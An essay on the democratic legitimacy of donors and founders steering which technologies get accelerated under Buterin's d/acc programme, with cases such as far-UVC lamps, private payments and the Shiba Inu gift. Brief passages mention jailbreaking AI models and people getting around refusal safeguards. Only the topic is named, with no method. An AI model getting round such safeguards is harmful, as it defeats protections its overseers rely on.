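# The democratic legitimacy of technologists choosing which technologies to accelerate

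## What defensive accelerationism proposes and what democratic legitimacy requires

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to develop faster. Its supporters want money and talent to go first to technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, provided they do not concentrate power in a few hands. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, set it out in November 2023, and much of its early following and money came from the cryptocurrency world. Nobody elected these people to steer technology, but what they fund may end up in everybody's schools, phones and hospitals.

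A decision is democratically legitimate when the people it binds or affects had a fair share in making it or can hold its makers to account. Whether the choices of d/acc's supporters are legitimate depends partly on what they are choosing and partly on which account of legitimacy one accepts. Theorists offer several accounts, and a grant can be legitimate under one but not another.

### A reply to Andreessen

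d/acc began as an answer to a venture capitalist. Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, described the market economy as a "discovery machine" that no planner could match, because the useful information sits with people close to the buyer and never reaches the centre. He cited the economist William Nordhaus for an estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% flows to everyone else. On this view nobody needs to pick directions for technology, and the people who offer to do so are the danger. Andreessen's list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and a class of credentialed experts whom he calls "unelected, and unaccountable".

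Buterin replied six weeks later with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade means more people die. But he disagrees about direction, arguing that some technologies make the world better more reliably than others and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the better ones: "We need active human intention to choose the directions that we want."

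The legitimacy of "we" choosing which technologies to accelerate depends largely on who "we" are, and Buterin's own examples partly answer that question. He says the ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund them. He credits public discourse that shaped the views of governments, scientists, philanthropists and businesses. Governments therefore helped make the choice in both cases. A programme run only by private donors and founders would leave the choice to a narrower group than in the examples that support it.

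The essay appeared days after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin called that board "undemocratic and unaccountable" because five people had acted on secret information and would not explain themselves until employees threatened to leave en masse. He saw the same fault in many schemes for handling dangerous technology, which he thought amounted to "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. Andreessen makes almost the same criticism of experts as Buterin makes of the OpenAI board, and critics of d/acc make it of d/acc's own funders.

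Buterin repeats the complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA*, posted on 28 November 2026, this time against a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander defends. Under that plan, safety-minded AI companies race ahead of their rivals, use the lead to make one very powerful system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that the other side in a conflict usually believes in its own cause just as sincerely, and that someone who pushes their own idea of justice too hard over everyone else's becomes hard to distinguish from someone selfish. He prefers a rule he learned from Alexander's older writing, which is to act towards others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. d/acc's donors may not pass this test, since they too act on convictions that the public has not endorsed. But they risk much less, because a donor who is wrong about masks wastes money,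 whereas a company that is wrong about superintelligence could, in Buterin's view, endanger everyone.

### What the "d" stands for

In *My techno-optimism* Buterin gives the letter four meanings: defence, decentralization, democracy and differential.

Buterin distinguishes technologies that make it easier to harm others from those that make it easier to resist harm, and he holds that free and open government survives better where resisting is easy. His usual example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a loosely governed country survive centuries of dangerous neighbours. He also expects defensive technology to reduce the need for force at home. Faster vaccines, for example, give a government less reason to pursue people who spread disease. He sorts the field into four areas: large-scale physical protection, biology, cyber defence and "info defence". Cyber defence differs from info defence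 in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can agree that a thief emptying a digital wallet is an attacker, but they may not agree on whether someone making a disputed claim in the news is one.

Decentralization means the protection should work without a powerful central operator. Buterin's examples include vaccines that local facilities can make from open instructions, and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. Democracy refers to tools that help large groups make decisions together, such as pol.is, software that looks for points on which otherwise hostile factions agree. Buterin concedes that he is stretching the word "defence" to cover these tools, and says that "democracy acceleration" would describe them better.

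"Differential" refers to an older idea, differential technology development, which writers on catastrophic risk and effective altruism worked out well before 2023 and a group of Oxford researchers restated in 2022. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. Suppose that a cheap method for making dangerous viruses will spread in ten years, and that vaccines good enough to blunt the threat will take fifteen. The world would then be exposed for five years. Bringing the vaccines forward by three years would cut the exposure to two years, and so would delaying the dangerous method by three. Either step is "differential" because it changes when one technology arrives relative to the other.

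Holding back other people's work usually requires a law or a treaty, so a public body has to decide, whereas speeding up one's own work requires money and willing researchers. d/acc relies heavily on speeding up, which is a large part of its appeal to people who build things and the reason its choices can go ahead without anybody's permission.

Buterin describes d/acc as a re-branding of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values. His January 2025 restatement, *d/acc* (2025), says supporters should build technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power, and should spread power instead of leaving it with a "singular elite" that decides what is true or good for everyone else. Buterin argues that defence, decentralization and acceleration are all necessary. Decentralized acceleration without defence leaves attack easy,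 so either catastrophe remains likely or a self-appointed protector takes permanent control. Defence under central control fails when the central authority is itself the source of the danger; he cites the World Health Organization's years of reluctance to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Defence without acceleration forgoes the benefits of growth, and he thinks it cannot last because whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

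The restatement also widened the programme to include anti-ageing medicine and brain-computer interfaces. Buterin added an axis running from "survive" to "thrive", arguing that the same research often serves both goals. Cheap imaging tools that help treat blood clots, for example, could also help connect brains to computers. Nearly everyone wants to survive a pandemic, but people disagree far more about what it means to thrive, so the case for consulting them gets stronger as the programme expands.

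In the same essay, Buterin also discussed slowing dangerous work, after critics in AI safety told him that acceleration alone would come too late. He favours legal liability first. If he became convinced that AI required something stronger, he would support a capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One version would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. He thus designs a formal procedure for slowing technology that requires approval from several parties, but proposes nothing comparable for deciding which technologies to accelerate, although he discusses at length how to fund them.

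### Why somebody has to pay, and choose

Economists call something a public good if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use does not use it up, as with a published study of how to disinfect air. Markets tend to undersupply public goods because producers struggle to charge for them. Buterin's working definition in *d/acc* is looser and covers projects that are valuable to very large groups of people but lack a natural business model. Under the economists' definition, a published recipe for a nerve agent is as much a public good as a published recipe for a vaccine, since anyone can copy either one without using it up. Buterin's definition requires the project to be valuable, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

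He also sees that decentralization makes the shortage worse. A company that gives away its designs and keeps no control over its users has given up the usual ways of making money, so d/acc projects often need outside support. Much of his work goes into funding mechanisms to supply it without central planners, but at present a good part of the money in them comes from wealthy individuals.

Buterin (2026) defends such donors in an essay on the balance of power, which a cryptocurrency news site ran in translation under the title *Vitalik*. He observes that markets underfund public goods, and that governments neglect projects that lack elite consensus or whose beneficiaries live in many countries. He argues that rich people can fill the gap, but thinks their giving turns harmful when it stops counterbalancing the state and starts to replace it in wielding power. The same essay presents d/acc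 as what makes a world of many powers safe enough to live in, because if everyone has good defences, fewer people will call for one strong authority to protect them. This argument concerns the balance among large forces and gives the people affected by a donor's choice no particular claim on the donor.

### Accounts of legitimacy

In the descriptive sense of "legitimacy", which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a decision is legitimate if people in fact accept it as rightful. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if they have good reason to accept it as rightful. People may accept a bad arrangement out of habit or because nobody told them about it, and they may resent a fair one. Buterin's theory of legitimacy is mainly descriptive.

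Buterin also gathered some descriptive evidence for *My techno-optimism*. In nine small social media polls, he asked whether people would rather let a single body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay AI by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The respondents were whoever saw the polls, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public. Even a perfect survey would show only what people will tolerate. He also did not ask about the case that matters for d/acc, in which private donors pick protective technologies and give them away.

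The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of normative legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens, or representatives they can remove, taking part in the decision. Output legitimacy comes from solving people's problems well. Vivien Schmidt, writing about the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure in between is open, whether outsiders can get a hearing, and whether officials give reasons and answer for mistakes. She doubted that a good procedure could make up for missing participation or poor results, but thought a corrupt or secretive one could undermine both input and output legitimacy.

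In these terms, Andreessen's 98% figure is an argument about output. Buterin's attack on the OpenAI board concerns input ("undemocratic") and throughput (the secrecy and the missing reasons), and it would hold even if the board had been right about Altman. If d/acc's funders answer their critics by pointing to lives saved, they are using a kind of argument that Buterin did not accept from the board.

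One answer to the question of whose participation counts is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why it seems wrong for a town to send its smoke over the next one. But the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is clear which options are being considered, so a consistent reading gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. On a narrower view, a state owes people a vote because it claims the right to force them, through fines and imprisonment, while a private person who merely influences others' lives owes them ordinary decency and obedience to the law. Defenders of the all-affected principle reply that people can find a privately built system as hard to escape as a statute. They can also weaken their demand, since a "say" might be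 a hearing or a right to reasons, and might vary with how much a person has at stake.

### The case of the lamps

Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, has paid for research on far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs in occupied rooms (*My techno-optimism* lists this research among the fund's projects). A similar funder could go further and offer a city free far-UVC lamps for its libraries, stations and schools.

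In the descriptive sense, the lamps are probably legitimate from the first day, because most visitors will never notice them. That could change within a week if a rumour about eye damage took hold. By the output standard, the funder chose well if infections fall by enough to outweigh side effects such as the ozone the lamps give off, even if nobody asked the passengers. By the throughput standard, legitimacy depends on whether the funder published its safety data and its reasons for preferring lamps to air filters, and whether a sceptical engineer could get an answer. Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source, which would help people inspect a lamp but would not disclose why the funder wanted lamps. The gift fails the input standard if the funder settles everything with a building manager. It does better if an elected council votes to accept it, though the council can only accept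 or reject what the funder offers.

The all-affected principle would give a say to pupils, cleaners and station staff, and arguably to people across the city who never enter these buildings but would catch fewer infections from those who do. The funder has consulted none of them, so it fails this test. The research grant passes under the coercion view because it forces nobody to do anything. Under the same view, the public authority that installs the lamps in schools owes parents a vote, because children must attend by law and cannot switch the lamps off, but the funder still owes parents nothing.

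The schools also show a difficulty with one of d/acc's main attractions. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin hopes for public health so well built into ordinary infrastructure that nobody needs mandates. A mask mandate is coercive, but voters can see it and punish the politicians who impose it. Replacing a rule with a device, such as a lamp in the ceiling, asks less of people, but it may also take away the chance the rule would have given them to decide the matter.

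The lamps may still be a good idea, since most people would presumably accept cleaner air at no cost. But it is unclear whether Buterin's promise that d/acc will distribute power extends to the choice of technologies. An open vaccine recipe distributes power over use, because anyone with the equipment can follow it and no company can withdraw it. The power to decide which recipes get funded and which never get written is separate, and a donor could hold a great deal of it while giving away every finished design.

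## How a technology comes to be called defensive and gets funded

Before a donor funds an invention as defensive, somebody has to describe it that way, somebody may check the description, and the donor has to accept it and set terms. If the choice turns out badly, somebody has to notice and be able to change course. d/acc has no official body for any of this, so essayists, grant-makers and individual donors do it, and Buterin has been involved in most of it.

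### Deciding what counts as defence

*My techno-optimism* divides defence into four areas, two in the world of atoms (large-scale physical protection and biology) and two in the world of bits (cyber and info defence). Physical protection includes satellite internet, because Starlink helped keep Ukraine connected during the war, and settlements on other planets, because people living there might survive a disaster on Earth.

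This map helps a reader place an air filter or a security chip, but it doesn't help them decide whether a technology belongs on the map at all. A missile, for example, is also a large object in the world of atoms. That decision depends on a separate judgement about whether the technology makes attacking or defending easier. Buterin defines attack broadly, as doing things that go against other people's interests and that they feel they need to react to. Read literally, that would include a factory that undercuts its competitors, so somebody has to decide which interests deserve protection.

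Buterin admits that the sorting will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring offence and nuclear power as neutral, and he notes that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He compares "defence" with "freedom", which people still find useful although they disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase it. He argues that unclear cases are a chance to understand the principle better, not a reason to give it up. This is a fair argument for keeping the word, but it is less helpful to somebody deciding on a grant. Countries settle many disagreements about freedom through elections and courts, and d/acc has no equivalent.

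The "survive or thrive" axis that Buterin added in *d/acc* makes it even easier for a technology to count as defensive, because so much research can serve both ends. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and also make a town less dependent on distant suppliers. Research on viruses that linger in the body after Covid may also matter for Alzheimer's disease and ageing. He also links different fields, counting brain-computer interfaces partly as "info defence" because they might let people convey their thoughts in more detail. Each link is plausible on its own, but a funder who follows several in a row can end up supporting work that has little to do with masks and vaccines, and an imaginative applicant could connect almost any project to something protective.

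Two days after *My techno-optimism* appeared, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, predicted that classifying technologies as defensive would prove "very tricky", because most technologies are in some sense dual-use, meaning that people can use them to harm as well as to protect. He shows that one obvious test fails for vaccines. Under this test, a technology is offensive if the group that holds it can use it to kill people elsewhere, and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. A group can cause deaths in another country by withholding a vaccine, yet nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Asking the owners does not help much either, since many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive.

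The vaccine example gives Buterin some support. If the danger is that one group can withhold a vaccine, an open recipe that many laboratories can follow reduces that danger. So the decentralizing half of d/acc sometimes corrects a weakness in the defensive half. It cannot do so for every technology, because spreading a dangerous tool may only increase the number of people who can misuse it.

Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves. He thinks this question can be hard to answer too, because people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping their listeners, and some of what passes for misinformation today will be conventional wisdom later. A donor who funds a fact-checking tool could also be wrong about whether it serves the public's interest.

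The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* instead defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo. Some protect it from interference (encryption), some warn of changes (pandemic forecasts), and some help people recover afterwards (insurance). This definition usefully covers sprinklers, which protect a building from fires that nobody started. It also doesn't imply that defensive technologies are good, since the status quo they preserve can be a dictatorship.

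The post's main example is research that makes AI models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their instructions. This normally counts as safety work, but if a regime uses AI models to monitor its citizens online, the same research makes it harder for those citizens to fool the models. Similarly, forecasting tools can predict an uprising, and a country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war. The post still predicts that most defensive technologies will do more good than harm, because people agree on many things worth preserving. That seems right for fires and epidemics, which almost everyone wants to prevent. But when people disagree about whether something is worth preserving, a funder who calls a tool for protecting it "defensive" is taking a side.

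### A worked case: private payments

Privacy tools have been part of d/acc from the beginning. Private payment software, which keeps outsiders from seeing who paid whom, protects its users from thieves looking for rich targets, companies that collect purchase histories, and a government that wants to know who gave money to the opposition, but it would protect an extortionist just as well. *Beyond Defensive Technology* similarly warns that anonymized data guards people's privacy but can also conceal illegal markets.

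Buterin's test is whether people agree on who the attacker is. They easily agree about the thief, but only someone who thinks the tax or the government is unjust would call a tax inspector who wants to see the payment an attacker. The same program therefore counts as cyber defence against a thief and as something closer to info defence against an official.

The answer to Nielsen's question about interests is that the program serves its users, who include the extortionist. The status quo definition doesn't settle the matter either, because each side can point to a different status quo. Supporters can say that people could always pay privately in cash, and that the program preserves this privacy as money moves online. Opponents can say that tax authorities can now inspect most bank transfers, and that banning the program would preserve this ability.

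Engineers can narrow the disagreement. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, could let users show that their money did not come from a known theft. But then somebody has to maintain the list of known thefts and decide whether to add payments to a banned political party. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* praises such cryptography because it avoids central operators who "impose their own definitions of who is good and bad", but a list of forbidden payments would bring such a definition back. Designers who leave the list out are in effect judging that protecting innocent users' privacy justifies hiding guilty users too.

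Many people would accept that judgement, and there are good arguments for it. But legislatures make this kind of judgement when they write bank secrecy laws, and different countries have decided differently. A donor who funds and publishes the program makes the judgement for users in all of those countries at once.

### Gitcoin's proposal for vetting

Buterin's essays describe what to look for but don't appoint anyone to check whether a project qualifies. Gitcoin, which gives grants to open-source projects, mostly around Ethereum, has proposed a way to check. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, its co-founder Kevin Owocki (2026) calls d/acc "a banner without an army" and complains that nobody has mapped the field thoroughly or separated projects that are really defensive from those that only use the word.

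Owocki would begin with the map. Gitcoin's early version uses Buterin's two axes, atoms versus bits and survival versus thriving, and Owocki wants to add energy as a third category beside atoms and bits. Each entry would explain in two sentences which offence the technology defends against and how. This modest requirement would improve on a bare label, because the backers of the private payment program would have to write down who the attacker is, and a reader who disagreed would have a specific claim to dispute.

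The vetting comes next and covers three questions. The first is whether the technical approach is sound and the team can deliver it, which investors already check. The second, which Owocki calls the theory of change, is whether a successful product would be defensive and could resist being turned to offence. The third is whether the project can support itself as a business, will always need donations, or needs some of each. Owocki warns that a defensive technology with only one funder is fragile in the way d/acc is meant to prevent.

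The second part is new, and Owocki's own example suggests it will be hard. He observes that people could reuse a system for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices or video) to make better deepfakes. A few paragraphs later he presents deepfake detection as "legitimately defensive" and as a possible multi-billion-dollar business. Both statements may be correct, since a detector might do much more good than harm even if forgers learn from it. If so, the people vetting a tool have to compare its benefits with its harms, not just ask whether it has an offensive use.

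*Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests that a tool malicious people might copy may still be worth releasing if it protects many people and could be used to hurt only a few, if it keeps those who copy it from obtaining something more powerful, or if only trusted users can access it. These considerations are sensible, but they require someone to decide how much protection one group must gain to justify a given danger to another, and technical skill does not qualify anyone to decide that for other people.

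Owocki wants one entity to do all the vetting, bring investors and philanthropists together around the projects it approves, and make the process "transparent and participatory". The entity would draw on venture capital, philanthropy, mixtures of the two, and larger sums for established projects. Writing on Gitcoin's site, he never says outright that the entity should be Gitcoin, but he says that nobody else is in a position to do the job.

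A single coordinator would save small donors a lot of work, since few of them can assess both a vaccine platform and a cryptographic protocol. But a project that one donor misunderstands can now go to another, whereas rejection by a coordinator that advises all of them might leave it with no funding. Publishing the reasons for each decision would reduce this risk, as would competing maps drawn up by people with different politics.

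The plan also has a conflict of interest. Owocki thinks the Ethereum community should be the main funder, partly because success in d/acc would make Ethereum more valuable. If that is a reason to fund a project, identity software that runs on a blockchain has an advantage over an air filter, regardless of how much harm each prevents.

None of the three inquiries covers whether the people a technology will protect want it. The word "participatory" might eventually include this question, but Owocki does not say who would take part or what they could change. He also says that every month without funding lets the offensive technologies extend their lead. If he is right, the coordinator would be under constant pressure to shorten any consultation.

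### Who pays for defensive technology

Without a common vetting body, each funder applies its own tests. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) describes Balvi as Buterin's own research initiative. Balvi supports projects against Covid and other airborne diseases. Besides the far-UVC research, *My techno-optimism* lists open vaccine projects, cheap rapid tests, air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, software that looks for outbreaks in public data, and studies of vaccine injuries. In January 2026 Buterin also set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on open-source, secure and verifiable software and hardware.

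Commercial investors have taken up the idea under the name "def/acc". Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs people before they have founded a company, started a programme of that name. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, promoted the programme at the start of its interview with Buterin. *Beyond Defensive Technology* calls def/acc both the programme's guiding star and its marketing spin. An investor has to expect a return, so a programme like this will tend to favour defences that somebody will buy.

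*Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) announced the largest sum, $500 million for Intercept, a philanthropic fund that aims to make colds and flu rare. Its backers, who don't rely on a slogan, will pay for air cleaning and for "broad-spectrum" preventatives, which each work against many viruses. RT, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, attributes the money to Big Tech and reports that the fund aims to take at least two therapies through the first two phases of clinical trials, in the hope that drug companies will then pay for the last phase. To prepare, the founders invited about forty scientists, drug-company researchers, investors and regulatory experts to a meeting at the payments company Stripe, where the guests discussed whether the goal was technically possible and why nobody had reached it yet.

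Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funds similar work and publishes each grant. These include $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria.

| Funder | Who chooses | Sum | Stated aim or condition | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi | Buterin, through his own initiative | Part of CryptoRelief's share of the Shiba Inu coins (Malwa) | Work against airborne disease, all of it open source (*My techno-optimism*) | Anyone with the skill can examine the designs |
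| Buterin's commitment of January 2026 | Buterin | 16,384 ether, about $45 million | Open, secure and verifiable software and hardware | Public criticism |
| def/acc at Entrepreneur First | The investor | Investments in new companies | Companies that build defensive technology | Customers and later investors can refuse |
| Intercept | The fund's managers | $500 million (Ransohoff and colleagues) | Broad-spectrum preventatives and air cleaning | Drug regulators can stop a trial |
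| Coefficient Giving | The foundation | $3.43 million and $754,525 in the two grants above (Open Philanthropy) | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Readers can look up grants by recipient and amount |

The checks in the last column are real, but none lets people appeal a funding decision. A regulator can stop an unsafe drug trial and an engineer can find a fault in an open design, but neither can make a fund spend on masks the money it planned to spend on lamps. Private donors usually don't have to give a hearing to the applicants they reject, let alone to people who never applied but will live with the result.

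Judging by these sums, d/acc's own institutions could govern little of the field. Intercept alone has about eleven times as much money as Buterin set aside in January 2026. Even if Gitcoin built an excellent vetting system and every Ethereum donor followed it, the choice between an antiviral spray and a better ventilation duct would still depend largely on Intercept, which has no obligation to use that system.

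Several of these funders have separately paid for air cleaning or far-UVC. Their agreement is some evidence that these technologies deserve money, but the evidence is weaker because the funders probably consult many of the same experts.

### What a donor's conditions can do

Balvi insists on open source, which is the clearest rule any of these donors attaches to its money. Buterin explains why in *d/acc*. The leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, and he thinks this has damaged public trust and encouraged companies and countries to treat the work as a race.

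Nielsen argues that technology gives control to toolmakers, even when the tools are open source, because only a tiny fraction of people can modify them and fewer still have the time. His own browser is open source, but in practice he uses it as it comes. This argument is weaker for inspecting open designs than for modifying them, because one competent critic who finds a fault in a lamp can warn millions of people who could never have found it themselves.

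Requiring openness also guards against one danger, that a company or government will keep control of something everybody needs. Other technologies carry other dangers. A laboratory that tests sewage for viruses could also test it for illegal drugs, and if the sample comes from a single hostel, the result points to a few dozen people. Publishing the method would not prevent this. The residents might prefer a rule that every sample must cover a whole district, or that the results go only to the health department. Donors set conditions against the dangers they have in mind, and Buterin, who has spent his career on systems without central operators, asks for openness. People worried about other dangers would have to persuade a donor to take those dangers seriously too.

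The same open-source condition makes a mistake easier to find but harder to undo, because nobody can recall a design once it is public. *Beyond Defensive Technology* warns that it is difficult to keep published science away from groups with other aims. This hardly matters for an air filter, but it matters a good deal for some biology. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivial to make and could destroy civilization. He thinks ignorance is the only protection against them, though he does not know whether any exist. If they do, an open-source rule without exceptions would be wrong for a laboratory that discovered one.

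### The Shiba Inu gift

Buterin has also given away a very large sum with no conditions, and has since regretted how the recipient used it. In August 2020 an anonymous developer known as Ryoshi created a joke currency called Shiba Inu and gave half of all the coins to Buterin. Ryoshi reasoned that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not sell (Fortune, 2021). According to Malwa, a reporter for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, Buterin says the creators sent him the coins without asking so that they could advertise his ownership. By the spring of 2021 the coins had a book value of more than $1 billion.

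Buterin expected the bubble to burst and hurried to get rid of the coins. He had split the key to them into two 78-digit numbers. One was on paper in his backpack, and his stepmother in Canada had to read him the other over the phone from his closet. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He then divided the remaining coins equally between CryptoRelief, a Covid relief fund for India, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, biology and nuclear weapons.

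People who held the coins found out afterwards. According to Fortune, the price fell by 33% after the gift to the Indian fund, cutting the coin's total market value by nearly $4 billion. Two other joke currencies that Buterin gave away lost 44% and 57%. The holders had some warning, since they had bought a speculative asset whose founder openly called the arrangement a vulnerability, but they still bore a cost of a decision they had no part in. The charities eventually got their dollars from people who bought the coins from them.

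The institute had shown Buterin a plan that covered all the major risks to humanity, along with work to promote peace and to help people find out what is true. The institute raised roughly $500 million from the coins. Buterin had expected it to raise between $10 million and $25 million, because there were so few buyers for so many coins.

News reports disagree about that figure. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) reports that the institute and CryptoRelief converted nearly $500 million between them. But according to Malwa, Buterin wrote in his post of 13 March 2026 that the institute alone cashed out about $500 million and that CryptoRelief did much the same with its half. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, which quotes the post at length, also attributes the $500 million to the institute alone. On Buterin's account, the two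 halves together brought in about $1 billion, so the $1 billion for AI policy in Malwa's headline includes money that went to medicine in India and to Balvi. InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups, lists the gift to the institute as $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, probably the coins' nominal value before the institute sold them.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* explains that Buterin wrote the post because people online were treating the gift as a sign that he helped set the institute's policy. He said that the institute had turned towards political and cultural campaigning about AI, and that he had privately raised his worries with it several times. By his account, the institute defends the change by arguing that AI is advancing quickly and that somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

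Buterin's objections follow from d/acc. The institute's main approach to biological risk, he wrote, is to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He considers this approach fragile because people find ways around the safeguards. He fears that supporters of the approach will then want to ban open-source AI, and after that to help one trusted company dominate the world. He also wrote that governments tend to exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. He praised some of the institute's recent work, including a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI that drew support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians. Eight months later, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, he returned to the danger of a single trusted company.

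The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page presents the same facts as a strength. It calls the gift "unconditional" and credits it with making the institute independent. It states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in decisions. The institute's staff develop its positions, and a board of five directors checks that those positions fit its mission. One director, Jaan Tallinn, has himself been a donor. The institute and Buterin therefore agree that he does not control it, and the dispute is over whether the institute has used its freedom well.

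Buterin could have kept some control by paying in instalments, tying the money to the plan he had seen, or asking for unspent funds back if the plan changed. He thought he was making a gift twenty to fifty times smaller than it turned out to be, which may partly explain why he didn't, since people take less care over the terms of a small gift. Afterwards he could influence the institute only through persuasion and publicity. The institute has enough money to disregard both. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, drawing on its endowment for whatever its income did not cover, and at that rate $500 million would last more than ten years, even without investment returns.

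Tighter conditions on Buterin's gift would not clearly have made the spending more legitimate, because they would have moved power from the institute's five directors to one donor. The gift gave the board the means to act for years without asking anyone for money. The OpenAI board that Buterin later criticised also had five members, and the public elected neither board. He faulted OpenAI's board partly for its secrecy, however, while the institute publishes audited spending figures and campaigns in the open.

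People without Buterin's fame have fewer ways to object than he had. They cannot expect several private conversations with the institute, or news coverage when those conversations fail. They can, however, vote out the legislators whose support the institute needs to pass the laws it campaigns for. Balvi can pay for a vaccine design or a new kind of lamp without a legislature's agreement, so the technical spending Buterin prefers avoids a democratic test that the political spending he regrets has to pass.

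The value of that test depends on how far money can sway it. The institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, and $26.7 million on grants to other charities. If the AI companies spend more on lobbying, as the institute implies in its defence, the institute's campaign may bring legislators an argument they would otherwise hardly hear. But a citizen who disagrees with both has no comparable budget.

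## The objection to private choice of technologies, premise by premise

A citizen who disagrees with a donor's choice of technologies, and has no money to fund a rival choice, could set out the complaint in five steps:

1. Technologies shape the lives of people who did not choose them.
2. Deciding which ones to speed up means taking sides between values on which people disagree.
3. The people whose lives will change have no vote on the decision and nowhere to appeal.
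4. Anyone who holds this kind of power owes those people a public justification.
5. So when donors and founders decide privately, their choice lacks democratic legitimacy.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "justification" means. If it means giving reasons in public, Buterin arguably meets much of the demand already, since anyone can read and criticize his essays. If it means winning approval through a procedure in which the people concerned take part, publishing essays is not enough. The conclusion then follows, but many defenders of private giving would reject such a strong demand for justification.

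### How technologies impose themselves

The idea that technologies shape lives much as laws do owes a lot to two American political theorists, Langdon Winner and Richard Sclove. In 1980, Winner described a tomato-harvesting machine, developed by researchers at the University of California, that was expensive and suited large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanization. Winner did not think anybody had plotted this. In the 1990s, Sclove gave the example of a Spanish village where people stopped meeting at the fountain and the communal washbasin once they had running water at home. He reasoned that if citizens should help decide the basic structure of their society, and technologies are part of that structure, then citizens should help decide on technologies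 too.

The harvester changed farmworkers' lives without their consent. Novels, religions and supermarkets also change the lives of people who did not ask for them, and nobody proposes a vote on each one. How easily people can avoid the thing seems to be what matters. In *Critical Dialogue*, an exchange of reviews between the political theorists Emma Saunders-Hastings and Theodore Lechterman, Saunders-Hastings accepts that the case for democratic control is weaker where an outcome has no significant unchosen effects on others. The case would usually be weak for an encryption program, which people can leave uninstalled, but not for a lamp in the ceiling of a railway station, which passengers cannot easily avoid.

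Several decisions also stand between a grant and an installed lamp. Engineers have to make the lamp work, a regulator may have to permit it, and somebody has to buy it. The project can end at any of these steps, and many funded projects never reach a buyer. A grant therefore gives the donor real power over which options later decision-makers are likely to have, but this power is much looser than a legislator's.

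Nielsen makes a broader version of the complaint against Buterin. He calls d/acc "fundamentally grounded in technocratic capitalism" and groups it with effective altruism, progress studies, techno-optimism and e/acc, the movement to accelerate technology with few restraints. He thinks that in all of them a few people do technology to everybody else, however much those others may benefit. He doubts that the freedom to opt out helps much, because avoiding Apple, Google and Microsoft altogether takes technical knowledge and thousands of hours that most people don't have.

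The label fits d/acc as it works now, because engineers design the technologies and wealthy people or investors pay for them. It would also fit most other technology, including much of what governments buy, so it does not show that d/acc is worse than the alternatives. Nielsen himself thinks Buterin's vision involves less redesign of society from above than the others do. Still, the charge is more awkward for Buterin than for Andreessen, because spreading power is one of d/acc's stated aims.

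### Whose values guide the choice

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the field of existential risk studies, which examines threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. The field had promoted differential technology development long before d/acc existed. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" combining three beliefs dominates the field. Total utilitarianism aims at the greatest sum of well-being. Transhumanism sees value in humans becoming something more than human. Strong longtermism gives overriding weight, in some decisions, to effects on the distant future.

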